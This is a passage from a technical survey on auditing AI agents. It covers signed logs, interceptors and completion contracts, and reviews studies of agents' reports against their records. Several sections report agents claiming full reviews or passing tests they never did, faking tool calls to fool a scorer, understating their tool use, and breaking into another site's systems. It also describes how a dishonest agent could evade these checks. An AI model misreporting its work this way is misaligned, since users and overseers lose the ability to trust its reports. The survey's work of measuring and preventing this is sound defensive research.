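Witnesses add network traffic and computation, however. With five witnesses per node, average traffic in the email network rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. File servers with two witnesses each dropped to about a third of their normal capacity, because every server also had to rerun the requests of two others. During short bursts of requests, the servers recovered most of that capacity by postponing the audits.

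PeerReview also can't verify information from outside the system. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale, which only other stations or a satellite could contradict. And PeerReview requires software to give the same output every time it gets the same input, and many hosted models don't. A witness could get around this by treating the model's replies as logged inputs and rerunning only the harness. That would show whether the harness handled the replies correctly, but not whether they came from M.

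Finally, PeerReview checks a node's behaviour against the reference version of its software, not against any promises made about it. If the reference version of B's harness is allowed to read neighbouring folders, PeerReview does not treat it as a fault when B reads them.

### Three logs for agents

Three designs from 2026 apply these ideas to agents. Zhou's interaction ledger is the third part of the framework that includes the capability certificate. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) combines authorisation, effects and replay in one record. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete record of what agents do on their computers, and presents PunkGo, a program that keeps this record.

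| | Zhou: interaction ledger | Rhodes and Kang: Proof of Execution | Zhang: PunkGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it logs | Exchanges between agents, or between agents and people | Permissions, refusals, effects and the inputs needed for replay | Actions that agents submit |
| Who signs | Sender and receiver | The gateway that grants permission and the recorder | PunkGo signs the root of its Merkle tree |
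| Measured overhead | About 1.3 ms per record in a working pipeline | About 2.7 ms per run | 0.7 to 1.3 ms per action (median) |
| Whom A has to trust not to omit anything | The ledger's operator | Whoever controls the agent's credentials | The agent |

The teams used different hardware and workloads, so the times don't show which design is fastest. All three times are much shorter than a typical tool call.

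Each record in Zhou's ledger names both agents and contains hashes of their certificates, the input and the output. It also gives the model version, the random seed and a hash of the skills, which a verifier needs for a replay. The ledger doesn't store the content itself, so in a dispute the parties produce the original texts and an investigator compares them with the hashes. In a test with five agents and real model calls, seven records added about 9 milliseconds to a run of about 60 seconds. Checking 100,000 records took 3.5 seconds.

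Both parties sign each record, which includes the hash of the previous one, so the ledger's operator can't recompute the chain as B's operator did above. Nobody can delete a record from the middle undetected, but the operator could drop the latest one without breaking the chain. Zhou states that no record can be deleted undetected, but elsewhere assumes that the operator won't omit or reorder records. A can protect itself by keeping its own copy of the last record it signed.

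**Proof of Execution.** Rhodes and Kang try to prevent omissions by controlling who can act. In their design, a job runs as follows:

1. A contract states what the agent may do and for how long.
2. The model proposes an action. A gateway checks it against the contract and signs a decision to allow or deny it.
3. If the gateway allows the action, it goes to the effector, the only component with the credentials to carry it out. The effector first sends an entry to the recorder and waits for a signed acknowledgement.
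4. The effector carries out the action.

A validator then checks that every effect had permission, that no effect followed a refusal, that the chain is intact, and that the inputs saved for replay match their hashes. The system issues a certificate only if the record passes every check.

Since the entry comes before the action, B can't make a change and then decide not to log it. But a crash between steps 3 and 4 could leave an entry for a copy that B never made. The rule also covers only lasting changes and external effects, so B could read the neighbouring folder without an entry unless the operator counted reads as effects.

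Rhodes and Kang give an upper bound on the chance that a record passes validation although the system broke one of its guarantees:

*P* ≤ *P*(broken cryptography) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

Here ε₁ is the chance that an effect was not recorded, ε₂ that the run used an undeclared input, and ε₃ that the recorder's clock went backwards. Cryptography makes the first term of the bound negligible, but the others depend on how well the operator runs the system. If there is a 1% chance that a second program has the effector's credentials and uses them, longer keys can't bring the bound below 1%.

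The prototype ran on one machine. The checks increased the time for a minimal job from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, or 65.9%, but increased the time for a batch of 50 parallel jobs by only 4.4%. The validator rejected every altered record in tests with 10,000 trials per attack, but none of these attacks used a stolen key. Rhodes and Kang also caution that if a contract permits harmful actions, those actions will still get a valid certificate.

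PunkGo checks whether an agent may take an action, adds the action to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. Proving that an entry is in a log of 10,000 takes 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. The agent carries out the action itself and submits a description with hashes of the input and output, and PunkGo checks only the format. Zhang acknowledges that PunkGo records what agents claim to have done. The log omits any action that an agent doesn't report, such as reading a folder.

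PunkGo also doesn't log the actions it refuses. If B tried to read a forbidden folder ten times, A would find no sign of it, whereas Rhodes and Kang's recorder would hold ten signed refusals. Zhang argues that agents can't keep probing because every attempt uses up part of a fixed budget. But in the process the paper describes, PunkGo rejects forbidden actions before deducting anything from the budget.

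Zhang tested tamper detection by editing one entry directly in the database, leaving the rest of the tree unchanged, and the entry's membership proof failed. An attacker with full control of the computer could rebuild the whole tree, and Zhang explicitly excludes that attacker. PunkGo can export signed roots for somebody else to keep, but the outside service that would compare them doesn't exist yet.

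### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or witnesses. The Act classes screening job applicants as high-risk, for example, but would not normally class ordinary file copying that way.

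These rules do not yet apply. Zhang gives the original date, 2 August 2026, but an amendment took effect six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk obligations as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

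## When the agent writes its own record

A hash chain preserves whatever B's software put into the log, so it matters who composed each entry. A job like A's file copy can leave three records:

- **The final report.** The model writes it when the work ends, for example "I copied the file and compared the two versions."
- **The agent's structured log.** The model fills in a form with fixed fields, such as "status" or "open issues". The result looks like machine data, but the same model composed it.
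- **The harness's log.** Ordinary software writes it as the calls and results pass through.

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, describes a typical harness log. Each call has an identifier, the tool's name and the arguments. The matching result repeats the identifier and adds the output, a time and an error flag. A call that never returned is easy to find because it has no matching result.

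Suppose B signs the statement "I compared the two files and they match", but its harness log contains no comparison. The signature still verifies, because it shows who made the statement (premise 1), not whether it was true (premise 3). A signed structured log has the same limit. If the copy is later found to be damaged, A can still use the signature to hold B accountable for the statement.

A signature doesn't make the harness's log true either, but at least the model didn't write that log. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) points out that the log contains the call and the result, but not what each program along the way received. If a gateway changes the destination of A's copy, B's log still shows the correct call, and an investigator may wrongly blame the model.

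B could also attach a genuine log entry to the wrong claim, such as by citing Monday's comparison as evidence for Tuesday's copy. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tie each claim to an exact passage in its source and to the steps that produced it. Their check caught 1,275 of 1,280 such swaps. They separately test whether the source supports the claim, because even a correctly attached entry may not support it.

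### Reviews of files that nobody opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how far agents' final reports depart from the record of their calls. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks, such as auditing the 100 files of a billing service or vetting 240 mathematical proofs. The researchers did not break any tools or pressure the agents, and all the files fitted into the models' context windows. They instructed each agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

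They ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. They counted a file as touched if a single line unique to it appeared in any tool result, including the results of subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). Even by this generous measure, 774 runs (67.9%) left at least one file untouched. The researchers had also planted defects in the files and counted how many each group of runs missed.

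| Coverage and report | Runs | Share of the 774 incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, claimed as complete | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| All files touched | 366 | n/a | 32.4% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. They make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs overall, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file.

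The false claim did not cause those misses, because an agent can hardly report a defect that it has not read. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the rest. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But their users knew to look further, while a user who reads "all files reviewed" has no reason to.

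Smyth and colleagues also ran six of the models another 1,200 times, half with subagents required and half with them forbidden. Subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but the number of misleading reports still fell from 276 to 183. A user who can't check anything is therefore better off with subagents, but a user who knows that a review is incomplete should trust its report even less if subagents were used.

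Smyth and colleagues made the tasks long and scattered the evidence because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the 67.9% figure does not describe everyday work. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged what each report claimed about its coverage, and software counted the files.

### Reports from everyday programming

Two studies used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed all 5,851 sessions, which contain 355,942 tool calls. They matched each claim in the final report to at most one action in the log and counted the actions left over:

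omission = 1 − (actions that some claim matches) / (all actions)

The omission figure averaged 0.906 over the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, so a report referred to about one action in eleven. Much of this is unavoidable. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Since each claim can match only one action, a report of that size can cover at most 4/59 of the actions, or about 7%. "I read the configuration files" counts as one action even if the agent read twenty. A summary can reasonably leave out fifty routine reads, but it should mention the read of a folder B had promised to leave alone. The omission figure doesn't distinguish between these omissions, and a reader who has only the report can't either.

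Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared agents' reports with the plans the agents had stated beforehand. The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. Part of this pattern follows from their calculation, which subtracts the report's overlap with the log from its overlap with the plan. If the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the difference can't be positive. But when agents had largely abandoned their plans, their reports still tended to follow the plans, and the calculation doesn't force that result.

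The unsupported claims are more worrying than the omissions. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposed change for others to review), but its log contained no command that creates one.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, He and colleagues estimated how common such claims are. They sampled 435 reports, one per session, and checked the claims against the records. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and at least two in 100 of those. "Unfaithful" includes claims that go beyond what the records establish, so some of them may be true.

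Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that an agent withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. In the rest, it had misreported what it saw, credited evidence to the wrong object or version, or given a faulty technical explanation. The sample includes only errors that users noticed, which may not be typical of all errors.

False claims often appeared alongside real work. In one case the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was meant to update had not changed. In another, the agent reported that its fix was running and healthy, but the health check, though real, was for the previous version. So if B reports a successful comparison, A needs to know which two files B compared.

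### Status fields and other forms

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims with the final state of a database instead of the log. Advani uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have finished a job but the database shows that it hasn't. In tau2-bench, a test where agents act as customer-service staff, they failed 1,730 of 9,876 jobs and claimed success in 616 of those failures, or about 6% of all jobs. False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures for the airline and the shop, but only 3% for the telecom company, where the simulated customer can check the state independently. The difference is a hint that independent checks discourage false claims, but Advani doesn't treat it as proof because only one setting had such checks.

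In a second test, AppWorld, the agent makes its claim in a database field instead of a sentence, writing "success" or "fail" at the end of each job. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome, so their field carried no information and Advani left them out. The other two wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed jobs for which they gave a status. The models in this test, such as GPT-4o, are old, and newer ones may do better.

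Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.6-sol, with a more demanding form. The model received 100 logs in which a tool had accepted a query but never returned the result, each followed by a question that couldn't be answered without that result. It had to write an answer and fill in a record with a section for unresolved items. In 70 or 71 of the 100 records, depending on the run, the model declared that nothing was unresolved. It reported the missing result in the record in all 30 cases where it also did so in the written answer, and in none of the 70 where the answer left it out.

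Rocchia also gave the model logs in which the query did return, and it never invented a gap. So a warning in such a record deserves attention, but an entry of "nothing open" is little evidence that there is no gap. A harness could check that entry mechanically by looking for calls without results. Rocchia tested one model and one kind of gap, wrote the form being tested, and was the only human rater.

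Numbers that an agent enters in a form can be just as unreliable. In *The Civilization Framework* (2026), agents reported how many tool calls they had made, and the researchers checked these reports against the transcripts. Whenever the counts differed, the agent had reported too few calls. The agents' own counts put them within their budget when they had actually exceeded it.

### Omission, error and deception

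An omission leaves something out, while an error is a false statement by an agent that misread its evidence or never had any. Deception means stating or hiding something in order to create a false belief. Comparing an agent's report with a log reveals a mismatch, but not whether omission, error or deception caused it. Smyth and colleagues therefore define overclaiming without reference to intent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich write that their results don't show intent.

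Many mismatches have an ordinary explanation. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that after a tool failed, agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. The most important factor was whether the tool's response marked the failure as a failure. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut the rate about tenfold. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), most invented tool use arose because the harness accepted a tool request and a final answer in the same output, so the model could answer before the tool had run.

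Unsupported numbers in an agent's paper are often misattributed rather than invented. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked 256 numerical claims in papers written by research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. Their automatic checker also failed to confirm many numbers that human readers could trace to the right source, so a claim that a checker can't verify isn't necessarily false.

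Other evidence is harder to attribute to confusion. When Rocchia asked GPT-5.6-sol directly whether any call had left data missing, it answered yes for all 110 logs, including those whose gap it later left out of its answer. This shows that the model could detect the gap, but not that it had done so while writing. Smyth and colleagues cite a stronger case from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. Some of the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls.

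*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) argues that agents can hide failures without intending to deceive, because training rewards answers that look complete and tools give only weak signals of failure. The damage to A is the same whether or not the agent intends to deceive, but the remedies differ. The full log makes up for omissions, and clearer error messages prevent many errors. If the agent fakes its transcript, only a record it can't write to will help.

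### Using a model to check the report

A could ask another language model to compare B's report with the log. Results so far depend heavily on the model and the method.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge whether logs supported claims, and a human coder checked 99 of its verdicts. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the coder found unsupported, and rejected only 7 of the 36 that the coder found supported. Because the model was so lenient, the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

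Advani tested five models as judges of whether a job had succeeded and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench, even with the full task specification, because confident closing language swayed them. A simple statistical classifier based on word patterns scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When each method could flag a tenth of the jobs for review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed about a fifth to a quarter of its verdicts.

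Yang and colleagues got much better results with FaithDetector, which uses the newer GPT-6 Astra and a list of typical reporting errors. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 60% when given only a one-line request. An automatic check can now be useful, but this one still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and the researchers tested it against their own labels on the same kind of coding sessions they had used to build the list. The check also depends on a trustworthy transcript. If B's agent can write to the transcript, FaithDetector is checking the agent's claims against a record the agent could have altered.

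### Interceptors and a reconciler

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose letting the agent keep its own record and collecting a second one that the agent can't alter. In its own record, called the Agent Execution Record (AER), the agent enters its intent, tool calls, observations and inferences for every step. It also records its plans and a final verdict with a confidence score.

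Meanwhile, three interceptors watch from outside the model:

1. **Tool servers.** A small program wraps each local MCP server and logs every request and response. The agent can't tell the wrapper from the real server.
2. **Shell commands.** A trap in the command line logs each command before it runs.
3. **Files.** A background process logs every file that the agent creates, changes or deletes.

The agent can read these logs but can't write to them. After the session, a program called the reconciler compares them with the AER. For A's job, the comparison might look like this:

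| B's own record | Intercepted call | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Read A's file | Read A's file | Match |
| Wrote the copy to the second site | Wrote the copy to a third site | Different input |
| Compared the two files | None | Fabricated call |
| None | Listed the folder next to the file | Hidden call |

Vispute and Kadam, who work on Oracle's cloud service, saw an agent in their own deployment report a search in the Montreal region when the call it had sent named Ashburn. The agent had named the right tool and had made the call, so a check that only counted calls would have passed it. Comparing the reported inputs with those actually sent reveals the mismatch, whether the agent was confused or dishonest.

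The reconciler summarises its findings as a fidelity score between 0 and 1, based on how many calls appear in both records, how many match, and how many are fabricated or hidden. Because the score is an average, it can obscure a serious problem. If B makes 200 calls and misreports only the one that sent A's file to the wrong country, 99.5% of its entries are correct. A should ask for the list of mismatches as well as the score, and refuse the job if any of them concerns a destination or a forbidden folder.

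Other designs check claims before anyone acts on them. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call. A claimed call without a receipt is fabricated, and a receipt for a call the agent never mentions suggests an omission. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) uses a separate process to sign the receipts and holds back the agent's reply until every claimed change matches one. It also distinguishes a call the system rejected from one that ran and failed. The check takes about 18 milliseconds per reply.

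### Where the interceptors are blind

Vispute and Kadam describe a planned evaluation but report no fidelity scores, so nobody can yet say how many false entries the system catches. The system's design also leaves some gaps. The file interceptor logs changes but not reads. If B runs a Python script that reads the neighbouring folder, the command trap logs that Python started but not which files the script opened, so the read may not be logged at all. The wrapper covers tool servers on the same machine, but many agents use remote ones. Bash, a widely used shell, normally lets a command remove a trap of this kind, although Vispute and Kadam write that the agent can't disable theirs. If the agent did remove it, the log would contain the removal but not the commands that followed.

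The agent does not control the interceptors, but B's operator does, because it builds the container they run in and holds their logs. A dishonest operator could leave out an interceptor or edit its output, so A still needs a TEE, a witness or a copy of the final hash to rely on the second record.

Even perfect interception can't show why an agent acted. Vispute and Kadam describe two runs in which an agent makes identical calls to check a database component, in one because it is working through every layer in order and in the other because it has recognised a code in the error message. Similarly, B might list the neighbouring folder because A's instructions were ambiguous or because it followed instructions on a hostile web page, and only B's own account distinguishes the two.

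### Whether the agent's reasons are worth keeping

Vispute and Kadam admit that an agent may rationalise its choices afterwards or write plausible filler. They still defend keeping its stated reasons because they are more useful than none, medicine and law also depend on self-reported notes, and the record makes it possible to test the agent's reasons.

Studies of medical notes give the comparison only partial support. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 patient visits. The observers confirmed only 38.5% of the groups of symptoms that the doctors recorded asking about, and 53.2% of the body systems that they recorded examining. The review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* reports better results for ordinary consultations.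 In two of the studies it covers, notes contained a median of 60% and 83% of the actions that had taken place, and correctly left out 90% and 97% of those that hadn't. Those notes were incomplete more often than false. Both sources concern doctors' observable actions, and neither tests whether the reasons in the notes were the real ones.

Whether some stated reasons are better than none depends on who reads them. Readers learned nothing new from Rocchia's form, though an AER, which the agent fills in step by step, might be more useful than a form it completes at the end. A developer looking for the cause of a failure can use a stated reason as a lead and discard it if it proves wrong. A can't do this when deciding whether to pay, because a dishonest or confused B would supply an equally good reason.

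The third argument is the strongest. If B writes that it will rule out a network fault, the intercepted calls show whether it tested the network. A mismatch shows that the entry is unreliable, though a match doesn't prove that this was B's motive. Testing the confidence scores doesn't require knowing motives. If B's agent states 90% confidence on 200 jobs and about 180 succeed, the number is informative however the model arrived at it, provided somebody other than the agent determines which jobs succeeded.

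## Measuring whether a service met its agreed quality

A and B need to agree on what success means before anyone can tell which of B's jobs succeeded. To check B's claim that it meets the deadline in 95% of its jobs, they need to define when timing starts, what counts as a finished copy, and which jobs belong in the total. Companies that run online services have settled such questions for decades and have standard terms for doing so.

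### Indicators, objectives and agreements

Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter in its guide to running large services, distinguishes three terms. A service-level indicator is a measured quantity, such as the time from A's order until the copy reaches the second site. A service-level objective is a target for that quantity, such as 30 seconds or less for 95% of copies. A service-level agreement adds consequences, such as a refund if B misses the objective.

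The chapter advises that an objective should state how to measure the quantity and under which conditions the target applies. It also warns against averages. If 90 copies take 10 seconds each and ten take two minutes, the average is 21 seconds, even though a tenth of the copies missed the deadline. Measuring the share of copies that meet the deadline avoids this problem.

Google calls the permitted share of misses the error budget. At 2,880 copies a day and a 95% objective, B may miss 144. If A orders 100 of those copies, B could miss all 100 and still meet its objective. A therefore needs a promise that covers its own jobs separately, rather than one that covers all of B's customers together.

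### Fulfilled, Violated and NotDetermined

WS-Agreement, a standard for contracts between web services, sets out the parts of such a promise. In the draft by the GRAAP Working Group (2005), a guarantee term names the party under obligation, the services it covers, the objective, and the value of meeting it, such as a penalty or reward. It can also contain a qualifying condition, which has to hold before the guarantee applies. At any time, the guarantee has one of three states:

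- **Fulfilled:** B is keeping the promise.
- **Violated:** B is breaking it.
- **NotDetermined:** nothing has happened yet that would allow a judgement.

WSAG4J, a program that implements the standard, also marks a guarantee NotDetermined if its qualifying condition doesn't hold, according to WSAG4J's *Guarantee Evaluation Example*. If B promised speed only for files of up to 1 GB and A sends 5 GB, a slow copy doesn't break the promise. This is fair to B, but it gives B a reason to claim that the condition failed, so A needs evidence about the condition as well as the copy.

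How undecided jobs are counted can determine whether B meets its target. Suppose 88 of 100 jobs are Fulfilled, four are Violated and eight are NotDetermined. B's success rate is 95.7% if the undecided jobs are left out and 88% if they count as failures. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for writing contracts for agents, counts undecided cases as failures for safety rules. For quality rules, it leaves them out of the rate and reports them separately. Counting them as failures would suit B's promise to touch nothing else, and leaving them out would suit the deadline, as long as A can see how many jobs are undecided.

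WS-Agreement explicitly leaves open how anyone should verify these states.

### AgentSLA and a complete objective

*AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, November 2025) proposes a contract language for agents. An agent may perform differently on identical jobs, and its performance may shift as its context changes. AgentSLA therefore lets a contract include the uncertainty of each measurement and use figures calculated over a window, such as the last 100 jobs. Its drift metric subtracts the figure for one window from the figure for the next. If B's average copying time rises from 14 to 18 seconds, the drift is 4 seconds, and A can see the slowdown before B starts to miss deadlines.

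Each measurement can include its source, with a confidence value and a reputation score for that source. Jouneaux and Cabot also extend ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, with properties such as how often an agent needs help from its user and how consistent its outputs are. They acknowledge that some of these properties, such as creativity, have no precise metric yet.

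AgentSLA offers a fixed list of metrics, and users can't add their own. The list includes response time, but B can respond before the file arrives. A2A doesn't include AgentSLA, so an agent that receives an AgentSLA contract through A2A will ignore it. The table therefore combines elements of WS-Agreement and AgentSLA in one objective for A's file copies, with terms chosen for this example.

| Part of the objective | Content |
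|---|---|
| Party under obligation | B |
| Jobs covered | Every copy that A orders from B, numbered by A |
| Qualifying condition | The file is no larger than 1 GB, and the second site answers when A sends the order |
| Condition for success | The file at the second site has the same SHA-256 hash as the original within 30 seconds of A's order |
| Target | At least 95% of jobs in each window of 100 orders |
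| Measurement | A program outside B's control checks the second site every 3 seconds and at the deadline |
| Uncertainty | Up to 3 seconds in the recorded arrival time |
| Undecided jobs | Reported separately; more than two in a window count as failures |
| Consequence | B refunds every late copy in a window that misses the target |

*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) argues that contracts for agents should also limit costs, because an agent can retry a job or delegate parts of it. B might meet the deadline by starting five copies at once and charging A for all of them.

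B's promise to touch nothing else should be a separate term, as WS-Agreement recommends for objectives of unequal importance. *Agent Contracts* (2026) instead gives each success condition a weight, so B could make up for reading the neighbouring folder by finishing the copy on time.

### Seven models and a 30-second deadline

In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) gave agents almost the same job as A. The agents had to copy a file to a second site and confirm that it had arrived, or delete a file everywhere and confirm that it was gone. The agents used Onedata, a live service that connects storage sites run by different operators. Changes take time to spread between the sites, so the service can accept a request long before the file arrives.

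Before each run, an operator fills in a "completion contract" from a template. The contract contains the condition for success, the start time, the deadline, the responsible party and the steps to take after a failure. The agent does not help write the condition. For a copy, the file at the target site must have the expected number of bytes. For a deletion, the file's path must no longer exist and no site may still hold any of its bytes.

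A separate program, which can read the service's state but not change it, checks the condition every three seconds for 30 seconds. The verdict is Fulfilled if any reading up to the deadline meets the condition, Violated if the readings show that the condition wasn't met in time, and NotDetermined if the program couldn't get enough readable results to decide. If a perfect copy of the file arrives after 31 seconds, the verdict is still Violated.

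Seven models from five families each did every task eight times. Of the 56 ordinary copying runs, 33 met the deadline and 23 missed it. The agents reported completion in 21 of the 23 runs that missed it, and failed to report completion in nine of the 33 successful runs.

Nearly all the agents that made false reports had looked at the service first. Six had found nothing at the target and reported success anyway. Five took the service's acceptance of the transfer for the file's arrival, and four mistook the size of the whole folder for that of the file. In another five cases the file did arrive, but late. Only one agent hadn't checked at all. (Elsewhere, the paper counts only four late arrivals among all 23 misses, so the two counts don't quite agree.)

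In 19 of the 23 misses, the file did not arrive while the researchers were watching, because the agent had ordered no transfer or had named the wrong target. Some models, for example, entered a site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the request, but nothing changed at the target.

The success rate also depended heavily on the deadline. Of the same 56 runs, none would have met a 10-second deadline, 24 would have met a 25-second deadline, and 36 would have met a 40-second deadline. A therefore learns very little from a success rate without a deadline.

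### Five ways to judge completion

Orzechowski and colleagues used the records of these runs to compare five ways of deciding whether a job was complete. They also ran 56 copies with an added transfer delay of 35 seconds, so every copy missed the deadline although the service appeared healthy. The table gives the errors. A false pass means accepting a job that missed its condition, and a false alarm means not accepting one that met it.

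| Basis for the decision | False passes, ordinary copying (of 23 misses) | False alarms, ordinary copying (of 33 successes) | False passes, delayed copying (of 56 misses) | False passes, deletion (of 16 misses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| Successful calls and a healthy service | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| A model that reads the transcript | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| One reading of the service's state when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
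| Readings until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are there by definition, because that row's method supplied the correct answers. The other rows show how far each less resource-intensive method departs from those answers.

Ordinary service monitoring did worst when the transfer was slow. It raised no alarm in 47 of the 56 delayed runs, because it detects broken services and every part of this one was working. A needs to know whether its file has arrived, which this monitoring does not check.

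The transcript judge was Claude Sonnet 5, which read the agent's calls and final answer but not the state of the service. It passed none of the 23 ordinary copies that missed the deadline, but it also did not accept 20 of the 33 that met it. In four of those 20, formatting errors made the judge's answer unreadable. On deletion, it accepted none of the 56 runs, 40 of which were successful, so the absence of false passes there is not evidence that it can tell failed runs from successful ones.

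Advani's judges erred in the opposite direction, accepting agents' confident closing messages as true. In a second test without such messages, they tended to treat a long series of calls as a sign of success. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, and Advani's judges had to answer yes or no, while the judge in this study could leave a case undecided. In both studies, the judge saw only a transcript, which may not show whether the data changed.

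For copying, one reading of the service's state was nearly as good as continuous observation, with a single error. For deletion, it wrongly passed nine of the 16 failures, probably because signs of a deletion can appear before every site has removed the data. A check that works for one task may therefore fail for another on the same service.

The researchers also tested whether agents do better if they know the contract. In a same-day comparison, they told one group the exact target, the condition and the deadline, and instructed it to keep checking. This group missed the deadline in 8 of 56 runs, compared with 23 of 56 for the other group. In six of those eight runs, the agents still reported the task as complete. A should therefore tell B exactly what it will check, and still verify the result.

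### Enforcing the verdict

In further runs, the contract software withheld each agent's report until the condition held. If an attempt failed, the software could call the agent again or wait longer, for up to three rounds and about two minutes. Of 112 copying runs, half of them with the added delay, the software accepted 109 as complete and ended three as unverified. Later readings contradicted none of the 109, but with a sample of this size, the true rate of contradictions could still be as high as 3.4%. The software also accepted all 50 deletion runs, and later readings contradicted none of them. The researchers had planned 56 deletion runs but excluded six because the file wasn't properly in place at both sites beforehand.

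An admitted copy could still be late. All 56 delayed copies and 29 of the 56 ordinary ones missed their original 30-second deadline, so only 27 of the 112 runs met it. The other 82 admitted copies needed a second chance. The records keep the first verdict, so A can use the file and still count the job as late.

The researchers could measure the extra model cost only for the two Claude models, which they paid for directly. Enforcement added 5% to 17% to that cost, based on eight runs per model and condition, excluding the cost of the storage service and the checks. The checks take little computing power, since 100 contracts at once used about a third of one processor core.

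The guarantee covers only what the condition checks. The copying condition compares byte counts, so a file of the right length filled with zeros would pass. A hash would catch this, but the program would have to read the whole file or get the hash from a trusted source. The copying condition also doesn't check what else the agent read or changed. Somebody also has to write the condition. A model reconstructed the right contract from each of the study's own 112 goals, but these followed two fixed templates, and ordinary requests are less regular.

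Orzechowski and colleagues studied agents that make mistakes and excluded agents that try to evade the check. A dishonest B could deliver the file, wait for the last reading and then delete it. If B also controlled the second site's answers, it wouldn't have to deliver the file at all. The 109 uncontradicted copies are therefore good evidence that a gate stops honest errors, but they don't show how well it would stop fraud. The study also covers only one storage service, two tasks and one kind of fault.

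### Whether the agent or the service was at fault

After a missed deadline, the software looks for the cause. It checks whether the agent requested a valid operation on the right file and target in time, and how the service's state changed afterwards. It then blames the agent, the service, both or neither, and chooses the next step accordingly:

- **Agent:** call the agent again with the correct target.
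- **Service:** wait and check again.
- **Both:** call the agent again, then wait.
- **Neither:** escalate the case and check once more.

The researchers tested this on the runs with the added delay, where they knew the service was slow. They could compare 55 of the 56 verdicts with the known cause. In 18 of these, the agent had never made a valid request, so the slow transfer left no trace and the software couldn't tell whether the service would have failed as well. The software's verdict was correct in all the other 37.

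The software did less well when no fault had been planted. A member of the research team judged 39 such failures without seeing the software's answers and agreed with it in 28 cases (72%). Most of the disagreements involved failed calls to the service or requests that came so late that the agent's delay overlapped with the service's.

A wrong attribution can slow recovery, but it can't cause a false pass, because the condition still has to hold. Attribution also saved work. Waiting alone would have completed at most 40 of the 56 ordinary copies, because waiting can't deliver a file that was never sent. Always calling the agent again would have been unnecessary in 13 ordinary runs and 39 delayed ones. But 72% agreement is a weak basis for money claims. If B's contract makes it responsible for the result, A can demand its refund without settling the cause, and B can take up the matter with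 the storage company.

### Testing a promise of 95%

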